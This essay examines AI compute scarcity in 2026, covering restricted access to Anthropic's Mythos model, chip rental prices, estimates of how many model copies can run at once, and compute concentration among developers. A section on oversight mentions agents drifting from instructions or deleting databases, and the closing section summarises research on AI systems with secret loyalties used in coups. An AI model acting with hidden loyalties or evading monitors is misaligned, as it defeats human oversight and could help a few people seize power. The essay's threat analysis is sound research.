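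The April terms fit the security motive somewhat better. Anthropic chose partners for the software they maintained and committed up to $100 million in free credits, enough at list price for 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. But this shows only that Anthropic could serve about fifty organisations. It had cut its subscribers' peak-hour allowances twelve days earlier, and could hardly have offered all of them a larger and more expensive model.

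Anthropic's June releases are a much better test of whether a shortage of compute explains restricted access. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. Producing a token should take about the same compute with either, so a shortage of compute can't explain why the public could have Fable 5 and not Mythos 5. OpenAI's conduct supports the same conclusion. Heim thinks OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic, yet Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reserved unrestricted access to its most capable cyber models for vetted researchers and partners.

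The June test doesn't explain the wait between April and June. A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic was still writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. The safeguards on Fable 5 may have been a compromise, since Anthropic had wanted them to be both strong and precise, but they were cautious enough to block some harmless requests. The extra machines may also have affected the timing, since Anthropic began rationing Fable 5 almost as soon as it was released. Security probably explains who could use the unguarded model, and security and scarce compute together probably explain why everyone else had to wait.

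To determine what limited access to Mythos, an outsider would need to know what a token cost to serve that spring, how busy Anthropic's machines were, and which organisations it refused and why. Historians can see from Lederberg's reply to Pople that the limit then was processor time, but nobody outside Anthropic has comparable records for Mythos.

Anthropic partly explained how it chose who got access. The expansion of 2 June added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it opened a three-tier access programme to which security professionals can apply. This is closer to the SUMEX committee than to a queue or a price, and like that committee it favours applicants who can make a good case on paper. The US government also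 influenced who had access. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

### Falling rents at the end of 2026

Rents for AI chips began to fall in November 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent that month, in most cases the first monthly fall on record, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Ornn, which compiles an index from actual rental deals, recorded larger drops over slightly different periods. The table gives Ornn's prices per chip per hour in late November, as reported by SpaceX资讯 in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). The peak prices are calculated from the percentage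 drops.

| Chip | Implied peak | Late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |

SpaceX, by then a major renter of chips to other companies, cut its price for small clusters from $15–$15.50 per chip per hour to $10–$12, about what Anthropic and Google were already paying for large ones. Until then, small customers had paid up to 50% more for the same hardware, and that premium is a fair measure of what the shortage cost them. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, or roughly $2.2 billion a year if all of them were rented full-time.

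Brokers meanwhile told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed. These companies were quietly looking for others to take the extra servers, according to *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden surplus among sellers.

This is evidence of easing, but it is limited. On Parekh's figures, the B200 cost 48 percent more in late November than in late August, so the fall reversed only a small part of the autumn's rise. Idle servers at start-ups also don't prove that the world has enough servers. According to SemiAnalysis, for most of 2026 the biggest AI developers and cloud companies took nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, because they could raise the money, and hardly anyone traded shorter leases. A start-up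 that had managed to get servers therefore had good reason to keep more than it needed, so some chips could sit idle while other companies turned customers away.

Some of the new supply was also existing capacity that had lost its customers. A US rule on remote access to advanced chips pushed out overseas customers who had been renting about 300 megawatts, roughly as much as Colossus 1. The owners of those machines are now looking for other customers, which lowers rents elsewhere even though no chips have been added. Nvidia and several partners are also bringing more than 600 megawatts of new capacity to market, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. By December, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, so part of the fall in rents reflects machines that were not yet running.

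In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, argued that there were now two markets, with prices falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for tightly connected clusters. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out both kinds. If he is right, the cheaper machines would be the ones that suit inference. A cluster of 5,000 chips would hold nearly seventy racks like the one in Epoch AI's example, but training a leading model takes far more linked chips than that. The easing would therefore reach users sooner than it reaches anybody who wants to train a new model.

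In the same weeks, however, Musk's SpaceX was looking to rent GB300s to run its Grok model, so that it could keep its newest data centre for training. Musk would consider only chips that were already powered and running, not capacity promised for 2027. So good inference capacity for immediate use was still scarce, even as prices for later delivery fell.

Users had benefited little from the easing by early December. Anthropic still charged Pro subscribers by use for every Fable model. The capacity that ended Claude's peak-hour limits is also not guaranteed, because either side can end SpaceX's leases with 90 days' notice.

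### A market in computer time

In October 2026, The Economist called for a more organised market in an article titled "AI compute is the new oil–and needs a new market". The usual proposal is a futures market, in which buyers and sellers agree now on a price for chip time months ahead. Sutherland had also called the auction at Harvard a futures market.

Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 B300s for 90 days next spring, or 2.16 million chip-hours, and buys futures at $11 per chip-hour. If the rent rises to $14.30, the start-up pays $30.9 million for the chips and gains $7.1 million on the futures. If the rent falls to $8, it pays $17.3 million and loses $6.5 million. The net cost in both cases is $23.8 million, or $11 per chip-hour. The owner of the chips can sell futures to fix its revenue in the same way.

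That certainty is the best argument for the idea. An owner that has already sold next year's hours risks less from idle capacity, so it can build more and borrow more easily. Smaller companies might also gain, because they could commit to a few months at a known price instead of competing with much richer companies for five-year contracts. Published prices would also give regulators and researchers a regular measure of how scarce compute is, which they now piece together from brokers and newsletters.

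Oil is not a very good comparison, however, because nobody can store computing time. Traders store oil when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, which ties next month's price to today's. Without that link, the price of computing can swing much further, as the price of electricity does. Chip-hours also vary more than barrels of a given grade of oil. They differ in chip model, cluster size, link speed, lease length and the competence of whoever maintains the cluster. If Musk is right, the prices of two kinds of B300 cluster can move in opposite directions in the same month.

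A contract that pays out in cash needs a reliable reference price. SemiAnalysis thought that short-term rental prices were badly distorted for much of 2026 because so few deals took place, and in a market that thin, a provider as large as SpaceX could move an index with its own list prices. A contract that delivers actual chips avoids this problem, but only if the two sides can agree on what counts as the same chip. A cash payout also doesn't guarantee access to chips. The start-up in the example is protected from higher costs only if it can rent 1,000 chips at the going rate, and in mid-2026 it might not have found anyone to rent them from.

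None of this would help a Claude subscriber who has reached a weekly limit, because a right to chip time does not include access to the model. It would not even protect a company that buys many tokens from a rise in token prices, because chip rents and token prices can move in opposite directions. In the autumn of 2026, rents rose while Anthropic's token prices fell, so a customer who had bought chip futures as insurance would have made money on the futures and paid less for tokens. If rents had fallen and token prices had risen, the futures would have added to the customer's costs.

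## How many copies of an AI can run at once

A futures contract can fix the price of a chip-hour, but the amount of AI work in a chip-hour depends on how many copies of a model the chip can run. In May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that lets readers calculate this number for a large part of the world's AI chips. Epoch counted the chips, chose a model, calculated how fast a rack could serve it, corrected that speed using measurements of real machines, and multiplied by the number of racks.

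### From chips to tokens

The chips were Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, from its Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, enough for 48,000 racks of 72 chips. Together they had roughly 40 percent of the computing power of all AI chips. The model was Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's index at the time. Some closed models were better, but outsiders know too little about their design to make the same calculation for them.

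Kimi uses 32 billion of its trillion weights to process each token. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 64 billion operations. Attention, the step in which the model compares the token with everything earlier in the conversation, adds more. A GB200 rack can do up to 720 quadrillion operations a second at the low precision of Kimi's weights. Reading one user's 8,000 tokens of input therefore takes about a millisecond of calculation, and writing a 1,000-token reply takes about half a millisecond more. A batch of B users takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds.

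Moving the data for the same batch takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. Serving software can overlap the calculation and the data movement by processing the next batch's input while it fetches data for the current batch's output, so the slower of the two determines how fast batches are served.

Besides batching, providers can use speculative decoding to read from memory less often. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI expects this to raise output by 1.6 to 2 times at a given batch size, but only while memory speed is the bottleneck.

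Real machines fall short of their advertised speeds, so Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version that appears to share the same design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their advertised calculating speed and 30 percent of their advertised memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds for each token. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce about 10.8 billion tokens a second, and the GB300s would bring the total to 20 billion.

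The number of copies that can run at once is the total number of tokens generated per second divided by the number each copy writes per second. Epoch AI assumed that 35 tokens a second was the slowest speed users would accept, and found in spot checks that popular models wrote between 30 and 60.

| Request (input and output tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
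| Short (8,000 and 1,000) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| Medium (25,000 and 1,000) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| Long (128,000 and 1,000) | 500 million | 14 million |

The long requests have 16 times as much input as the short ones, but total output falls 40-fold because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. If users wanted answers twice as fast, the number of copies that could run at once would fall by half or more.

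The range from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second covers three different workloads, and each figure has its own margin of error. Before the correction, Epoch AI's formulas overestimated the output of the measured runs fivefold on average. They were more accurate for the runs with the highest output, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figure for a full rack is an extrapolation. An error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

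### Why a leading model runs far fewer copies

Actual use in early 2026 was well below the short-request figure. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all providers processed a total of about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. If one token in nine was output, as in the short requests, they produced 560 million output tokens a second, equivalent to 16 million copies writing at 35 tokens a second. Companies were turning customers away even though the Blackwell chips alone could apparently have run 35 times as many copies.

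The explanation is that 570 million is a ceiling. Reaching it would require every Blackwell chip to run Kimi around the clock in full batches, with no chips used for training or research and no variation in demand between busy and quiet hours. It would also require a mid-sized model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sold for 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI kept about half of its price as margin and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, sold close to cost, which would mean that a GPT-5.5 token cost nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi token.

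A single developer also has only a fraction of the world's chips. From OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total above 15 million, so OpenAI had about 11 percent. The next table applies these adjustments in turn, along with the 60 percent of compute that Heim said went to research and development.

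| Copies of | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi on all Blackwell chips | 570 million | 14 million |
| Kimi on all AI chips | 1.4 billion | 36 million |
| Kimi on OpenAI's chips | 160 million | 4 million |
| Kimi on the 40 percent left for customers | 65 million | 1.6 million |
| A model 3.75 times as costly to serve | 17 million | 430,000 |

These figures illustrate the size of each adjustment and are not an estimate of OpenAI's real capacity. The second row is generous, because older chips handle long conversations much less well than their computing power suggests. Still, the last row helps explain the shortage. Seventeen million copies handling short requests can serve far more than 17 million people, because people in a chat spend most of their time reading or typing. An agent working through a long task hardly pauses, so a few hundred thousand customers with one agent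 each would fill the machines.

Software engineers could provide that demand. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, some people at Apple may use $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in mid-2025 about 47 percent of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users consumed tokens at the Apple or Meta rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is two-thirds of what the Blackwell chips could produce with medium requests and eight times what they could produce with long ones.

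### Agents that keep their place

The figure for long requests is too low because Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, in which the model processes all 128,000 input tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes. An agent usually adds only a few thousand tokens at each step, and with caching the rack has to process only those. This could save a lot of computation, because processing the input accounts for most of the work in long requests.

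Memory then becomes the limit. Each long conversation takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the Blackwell racks could hold roughly 170 million of them with no space left for anything else, and memory that full would slow every copy down. Those chips could therefore probably support between 14 million and 170 million long-running agents for a model like Kimi.

Newer benchmarks measure agents directly. SemiAnalysis, whose runs Epoch AI used for calibration, has added tests based on agents' coding traffic to its single-exchange tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI systems, replays recorded coding sessions on a machine to find the largest number of agents it can serve at acceptable speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results of this kind from Nvidia, in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an H200 ran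 1.4. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run 86 million agents, though only with a model like the one in the benchmark. Because the GB300 ran about 40 times as many agents as the H200, a count of chips is of little use for estimating the number of agents unless the type of chip is also known.

A later estimate from the same organisation, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), uses benchmarks like these. Li and Bye started from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many GB300-class chips could be made with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents per chip, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

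The number of AI agents that can run at once depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 to 170 million for today's leading models and 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, or 30 to 60 times as many as with Fable 5. Because an agent can run for 168 hours a week and a person works about 40, the total for leading models equals the working hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. This comparison doesn't account for the fact that an agent can write much faster than a person, or that the quality of its work varies. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips out of use well past 2027.

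### Whether supply is catching up

In Epoch AI's May estimate, supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If those rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. The supply figure is based on computing power because it was growing more slowly than memory speed, which was growing 4.1-fold a year.

Six months later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported faster growth for agents. The capacity to run them had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while processing power had risen 2.6-fold. The higher figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Agents with long conversations depend heavily on both.

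If demand does grow tenfold a year, this only delays a shortage. Starting from supply at five times demand, demand catches up in about 18 months if supply grows 3.4-fold a year, and in about 25 months if it grows 4.6-fold. The improvement may also be hard to repeat. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold, growth in the total must eventually slow to the same rate, and further gains for agents would have to come from better memory, links or software.

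The tenfold figure for demand matters more but is much less certain. It combines small models with large ones, and some of the growth came from falling prices. If demand for the largest models grows only fivefold a year, supply growing 4.6-fold a year would almost keep up.

Li and Bye's revenue figures give a stronger reason to doubt that the shortage will last. They calculate that if only a fifth of the compute in their estimate served paying customers, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Even if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So developers couldn't sell all that capacity at today's prices. They would have to cut prices, use more of the chips themselves or leave some idle. Lower prices would attract new uses, as they did with mainframes, but would also leave fewer people without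 compute. The fall in chip rents in late 2026 is consistent with this, though it is far too small to settle the question.

Demand therefore probably outgrew the supply of large models in 2026. Li's finding doesn't change that conclusion, but it makes a permanent shortage less likely.

### Ord's argument that new models will start with few copies

After a developer trains a leading model, it can run the model on the same chips. Amodei has estimated that those chips could run "millions" of copies. The number matters because it determines how much effect a new model can have on the day it is ready. Such estimates hold the amount of compute per task fixed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considered what happens if that amount rises.

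Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that fewer copies can run at once if developers improve their models mainly by using more inference on each task. A model that needs 100 times the inference can work on only 1 percent as many tasks at once as an equally capable model that got its ability from training. Ord notes that the same number of copies could run instead, each at one hundredth of the speed. Either way, the number of tasks the chips can complete in a day falls by the same factor.

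Each tenfold increase in inference could also make a task up to ten times as expensive, so the first AI able to do a job might cost more than a person's wages. Employers would then have little reason to replace anyone at first. Ord says this would reduce a new model's immediate impact. Researchers could study the model, and policymakers could watch demonstrations of it, before it had much effect on the economy.

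The 1 percent figure is correct only if every task needs the extra inference. Ord points out that a developer can use 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. Suppose 5 percent of tasks need 100 times the compute and the rest need no more than before. The average task then takes about six times as much compute, and the chips can handle about 17 percent as many tasks. Most users would notice longer waits or tighter limits, and only those with the hardest problems would need the full hundredfold increase in compute.

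Falling costs also shorten the delay. Stewart reports that over the past three years the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in cost would be offset in less than two years. Ord's claim was about a model's first impact, so this doesn't refute it, but it limits how long governments could rely on the delay. If each new generation needs far more inference than the last, though, the delay would recur with every release.

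Developers could shorten it further by using inference during training. One model spends a long time on difficult problems, and the developer trains the next model on the results so that it can reach similar answers with less computation. Ord discusses this possibility and cites reports that OpenAI may have used runs of its o1 model to train o3. Only a few copies of the first model would run at once, but its successor might run in larger numbers because each answer would take less compute.

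### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A developer can run a great many copies of an AI on a small share of the world's compute if it uses that whole share for one purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started and wrote around 130 billion output tokens (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

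If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second, close to the speed Epoch AI assumed. Together they would have worked 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. The true total was probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during that time.

The run used a tiny part of the world's capacity. It produced about 410,000 tokens a second, which is 0.08 percent of what the Blackwell chips could produce with long requests. A model the size of Kimi would need about 2,800 chips to produce tokens at that rate. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, so each token may well have taken far more compute. If each took 100 times as much, the run would have needed about 280,000 Blackwell chips, more than the total number of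 chips in Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rented. To free that many for four days, OpenAI would have had to stop a great deal of other work.

The actual bill suggests it had no need to. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Few customers would pay that much for a single answer, but a large developer can whenever the answer seems worth having.

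Some important results need far fewer agents. OpenAI's agents also solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours, which is at most 5,000 agent-hours.

Ord's argument therefore applies much better to a model's effect on the whole economy than to what its developer can do with it. With 1 percent as many copies, the developer could not replace millions of office workers in the first month, but it could still run tens of thousands of copies on a few problems it cares about, possibly including its own research. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that their use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. No supply of chips can support that growth for long, but while it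 lasts, it can shift an increasing share of a developer's compute from customers to its own staff.

### What fewer copies would mean for oversight

When chips are scarce, fewer agents run and there is less activity of every kind to check. A company that can run 400,000 agents instead of 4 million has a tenth as many sessions in which an agent might delete a database or break into another system. Reviewers have fewer incidents to examine and can spend longer on each.

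Having fewer copies would help oversight less if the reason were that each task used more tokens, as Ord suggests. The chips would be just as busy and would generate about as many tokens in total. A monitor that reads all of an agent's reasoning would therefore have about as much to read as before, although someone who checks only finished work would have 1 percent as much to check.

Each of the remaining agents would also need closer attention. Developers would save expensive inference for the hardest and most valuable tasks, which tend to be long. An agent that works for days has more time to drift from its instructions, and an early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards. A reviewer may have to read hundreds of earlier steps to judge whether the latest one is harmful. A thousand agents working on a power company's software could pose more risk than a million that summarise documents.

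Slower copies would be easier to supervise than fewer copies at full speed. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If such a system became 100 times slower, a person could follow its work and step in before it finished. The Navier–Stokes agents showed no sign of such a slowdown. Each wrote about 30 words a second, several times faster than most people read. Together they wrote roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read full-time. OpenAI said it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, and at that volume most of the monitoring must have been automatic.

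The delay that Ord describes would help oversight only if somebody used it. While a model is too expensive to sell widely, outside evaluators have time to test it, provided the developer gives them access. During the same months, the developer can run the model internally for any purpose. A government that tracked only the number of copies in public use would see very little activity, even if the developer had 10,000 agents working on a single project.

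## Who gains power when inference is scarce

A developer can put more agents to work on its own projects if it controls more compute and sells less of it. The table shows how much compute, in H100-equivalents, five leading developers used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each median by 16 million, Epoch AI's central estimate of the world's working AI compute at the time.

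| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the world total depends on how long new chips wait before anyone switches them on. If they wait six months instead of three, the total falls to about 12 million and the five's share rises to roughly half. The rest of the world's compute probably went to smaller developers, companies that host open models, and AI for images, biology and robots. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's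 AI compute, but Epoch AI guesses that their AI labs get around half of it. Much of the other half serves Google's cloud customers or runs the systems that pick posts and advertisements on Instagram.

A developer can use a chip without controlling it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude on their own clouds, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimates count those chips as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them. The estimates leave out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models. Whether such chips are counted can change a developer's figure by 10 to 25 percent. A developer may be unable to move them to its own research, so they bring it revenue but less freedom than the table suggests.

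### Whether two companies will soon use most of it

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI projected the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming they started with 20 percent of the world's compute and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's total kept tripling each year. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. At the end of 2028 it would be 47 percent, or 36 percent if they started with 15 percent, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

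Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made a bolder forecast in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Renting a megawatt of chips for a year usually cost $10 to $15 million, he said, while Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. He argued that a company that earns far more from a chip than other buyers can outbid them, spend the profit on a better model and earn even more from the next chip.

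Patel gave enough numbers to check the forecast. He expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to just over 200. The next table starts the two companies at 4 gigawatts and applies Patel's shares, using the midpoint where he gave a range. It includes two versions of 2028. In one, the companies take half of the new capacity, the share Patel expects them to be taking by late 2027. In the other, they take three-quarters, the share he thinks they would need to reach 100 gigawatts.

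| Year | World adds | Share to the two companies | Their total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 13 GW | 16% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 35.5 GW | 27% |
| 2028, lower | 70 GW | 50% | 70.5 GW | 35% |
| 2028, higher | 70 GW | 75% | 88 GW | 44% |

Measured in electricity, the two companies' share stays below half in both versions. But Patel was counting computing power, and he pointed out that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If each watt added from 2026 on counts as four older ones, their share rises to 52 percent in the higher version and 42 percent in the lower. For the forecast to hold, they would therefore have to take about three-quarters of the capacity the world adds in 2028. Patel doubted that the market could support this. He thought they would have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt, and that Google,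 Meta or Amazon might refuse to sell so much.

Other buyers have already paid prices like that, at least for small amounts, so Anthropic isn't the only buyer for whom a chip is worth that much. At about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the late-November rent for a B300 comes to $43 million a year per megawatt. Most capacity is on long contracts at lower prices, so this doesn't prove that another buyer could match Anthropic for a whole gigawatt.

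Patel's forecast also assumes that the two companies can keep selling their best models. If safety concerns or regulation make them hold a model back, rivals catch up with the models they are still selling, and revenue per megawatt drops. His expectations have also changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, he said on the same Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI would end the year with far more compute than Anthropic, but by August he expected both to finish above 5 gigawatts. A combined share of between a third and a half by the end of 2028 seems more likely than a clear majority, though even a third would be about twice their 2025 share.

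### Selling inference or keeping it

A developer that has secured compute must divide it between customers and its own research. Suppose a megawatt costs c dollars a year and earns r dollars a year when it serves customers. To pay the whole compute bill, the share that has to serve customers is

c / r

If c is $13 million and r is $35 million, the share is 37 percent. If r rises to $65 million, the share falls to 20 percent. Salaries and other costs raise both percentages. So when customers pay more, a developer has to serve fewer of them and can keep more compute for itself.

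Patel expects developers to keep it. He said they had typically used 50 percent of their compute for research, 10 percent for building the finished model and 40 percent for inference. He thinks the inference share will fall, because their boards would rather build a much better model than pay dividends. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), objected that higher revenue also makes research more expensive, since every megawatt used for research could have earned that revenue. If each megawatt earned $100 million a year, a company that moved 2 of its 20 gigawatts from customers to research would give up $200 billion a year, and its shareholders might well object if it were publicly traded.

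There is little evidence on whether research's share of compute is rising or falling. Dylan Patel inferred a shift towards research at Anthropic because its monthly revenue gains levelled off while it kept adding compute, but competition or a delayed release could also explain the levelling off. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite shift at OpenAI, where research took more than half of compute in 2024 and about half in 2025.

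Chips may be hard to take away from researchers, as events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest. The company had restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the week after the restriction. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. At least in that kind of work, chips that researchers couldn't use for one project mostly went to another project instead of to customers.

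### How much AI OpenAI's own researchers use

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. Fortune (2026) called the September post unusually granular, and few outsiders had seen such figures before.

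By November the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). That is eight times the $300 that some Apple employees reportedly may use. The figure for top researchers was $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Use has also risen sharply in other departments. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 56-fold in research and 13-fold among the company's lawyers. According to SmarterX, which produces a podcast about AI, OpenAI does not cap its employees' usage, so they face no equivalent of the weekly limits that AI companies set for subscribers.

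OpenAI hasn't said what share of its compute these agents use. If 2,000 researchers averaged $5,000 a day each, the annual bill would be about $3.7 billion at list prices, which include a profit margin. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so agents would use well under a tenth of the total, and experiments and training would be a much bigger reason for limits on customers. But at the monthly doubling Emberson found, the annual bill would reach $29 billion after three months.

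Willison guessed that spending had jumped because OpenAI's researchers got a model the company had not yet released. If so, customers could not have bought the same help at any price.

OpenAI's defence in *The work now within reach* is that research by agents can improve the models and infrastructure that customers depend on. This is plausible, since better serving software produces more tokens from the same chips. But writing that software is so far one of the agents' weaker areas. In October they completed only 25 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models, compared with 79 percent of those that involved monitoring training runs.

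### How more compute could become more power

In the most ordinary case, scarcity shifts power because providers give better service to customers who pay more. According to Patel, the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-5.6. (Jane Street also sponsors the podcast.) A trader who gets an answer first profits partly at the expense of slower traders, so the price it will pay for speed overstates the benefit to everyone else. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) adds that richer users may get more verification as well as more reasoning. Poorer users' answers would then be less reliable as well as slower, and the lower reliability would be hard to notice because providers hide much of the model's reasoning.

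Gaps between users can come from know-how as well as from a shortage of chips. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that 21 percent of active users at the most advanced client firms used plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9 percent at typical firms. At OpenAI, the figure was 95 percent. Typical firms could have used plugins too, so part of OpenAI's lead comes from knowing how to use its own products.

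Early access gives an advantage that rivals cannot buy. If a bank gets a model like Mythos months before its competitors do, it can repair its software first. A state that gets the model first can also find flaws in other countries' systems before anyone fixes them. A shortage of compute, like a concern about security, gives a developer grounds to choose who gets access first.

The most extreme possibility is that a small group uses AI workers to take control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how this could happen. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but would depend on them less if AI systems could do their jobs. The paper warns of AI workers that obey only the head of a company or government, AI systems that an insider has trained to have secret loyalties, and exclusive access by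 a few people to systems that excel at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Scarcity matters most for exclusive access to the best models. When compute is short, a developer has an innocent commercial reason to keep its best model for itself. People hoarding it for political ends could give the same reason, and few outsiders would find it suspicious. Scarcity also stops others from keeping up. If compute were plentiful, courts, journalists and rival agencies could run their own agents to uncover a plot. The plotters' share of capable agents therefore matters more than the total number.

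Dwarkesh Patel estimated how fast that workforce might grow. A leading developer's compute increases four- or fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds, so the developer's supply of AI labour at that level grows at least tenfold a year. If OpenAI had 10 million AI workers in 2026, as he assumes, it would have a billion in 2028. The starting figure looks high for agents that work continuously on a leading model. The growth rate also applies only to a fixed level of ability, so the number of copies of the newest model could grow much more slowly.

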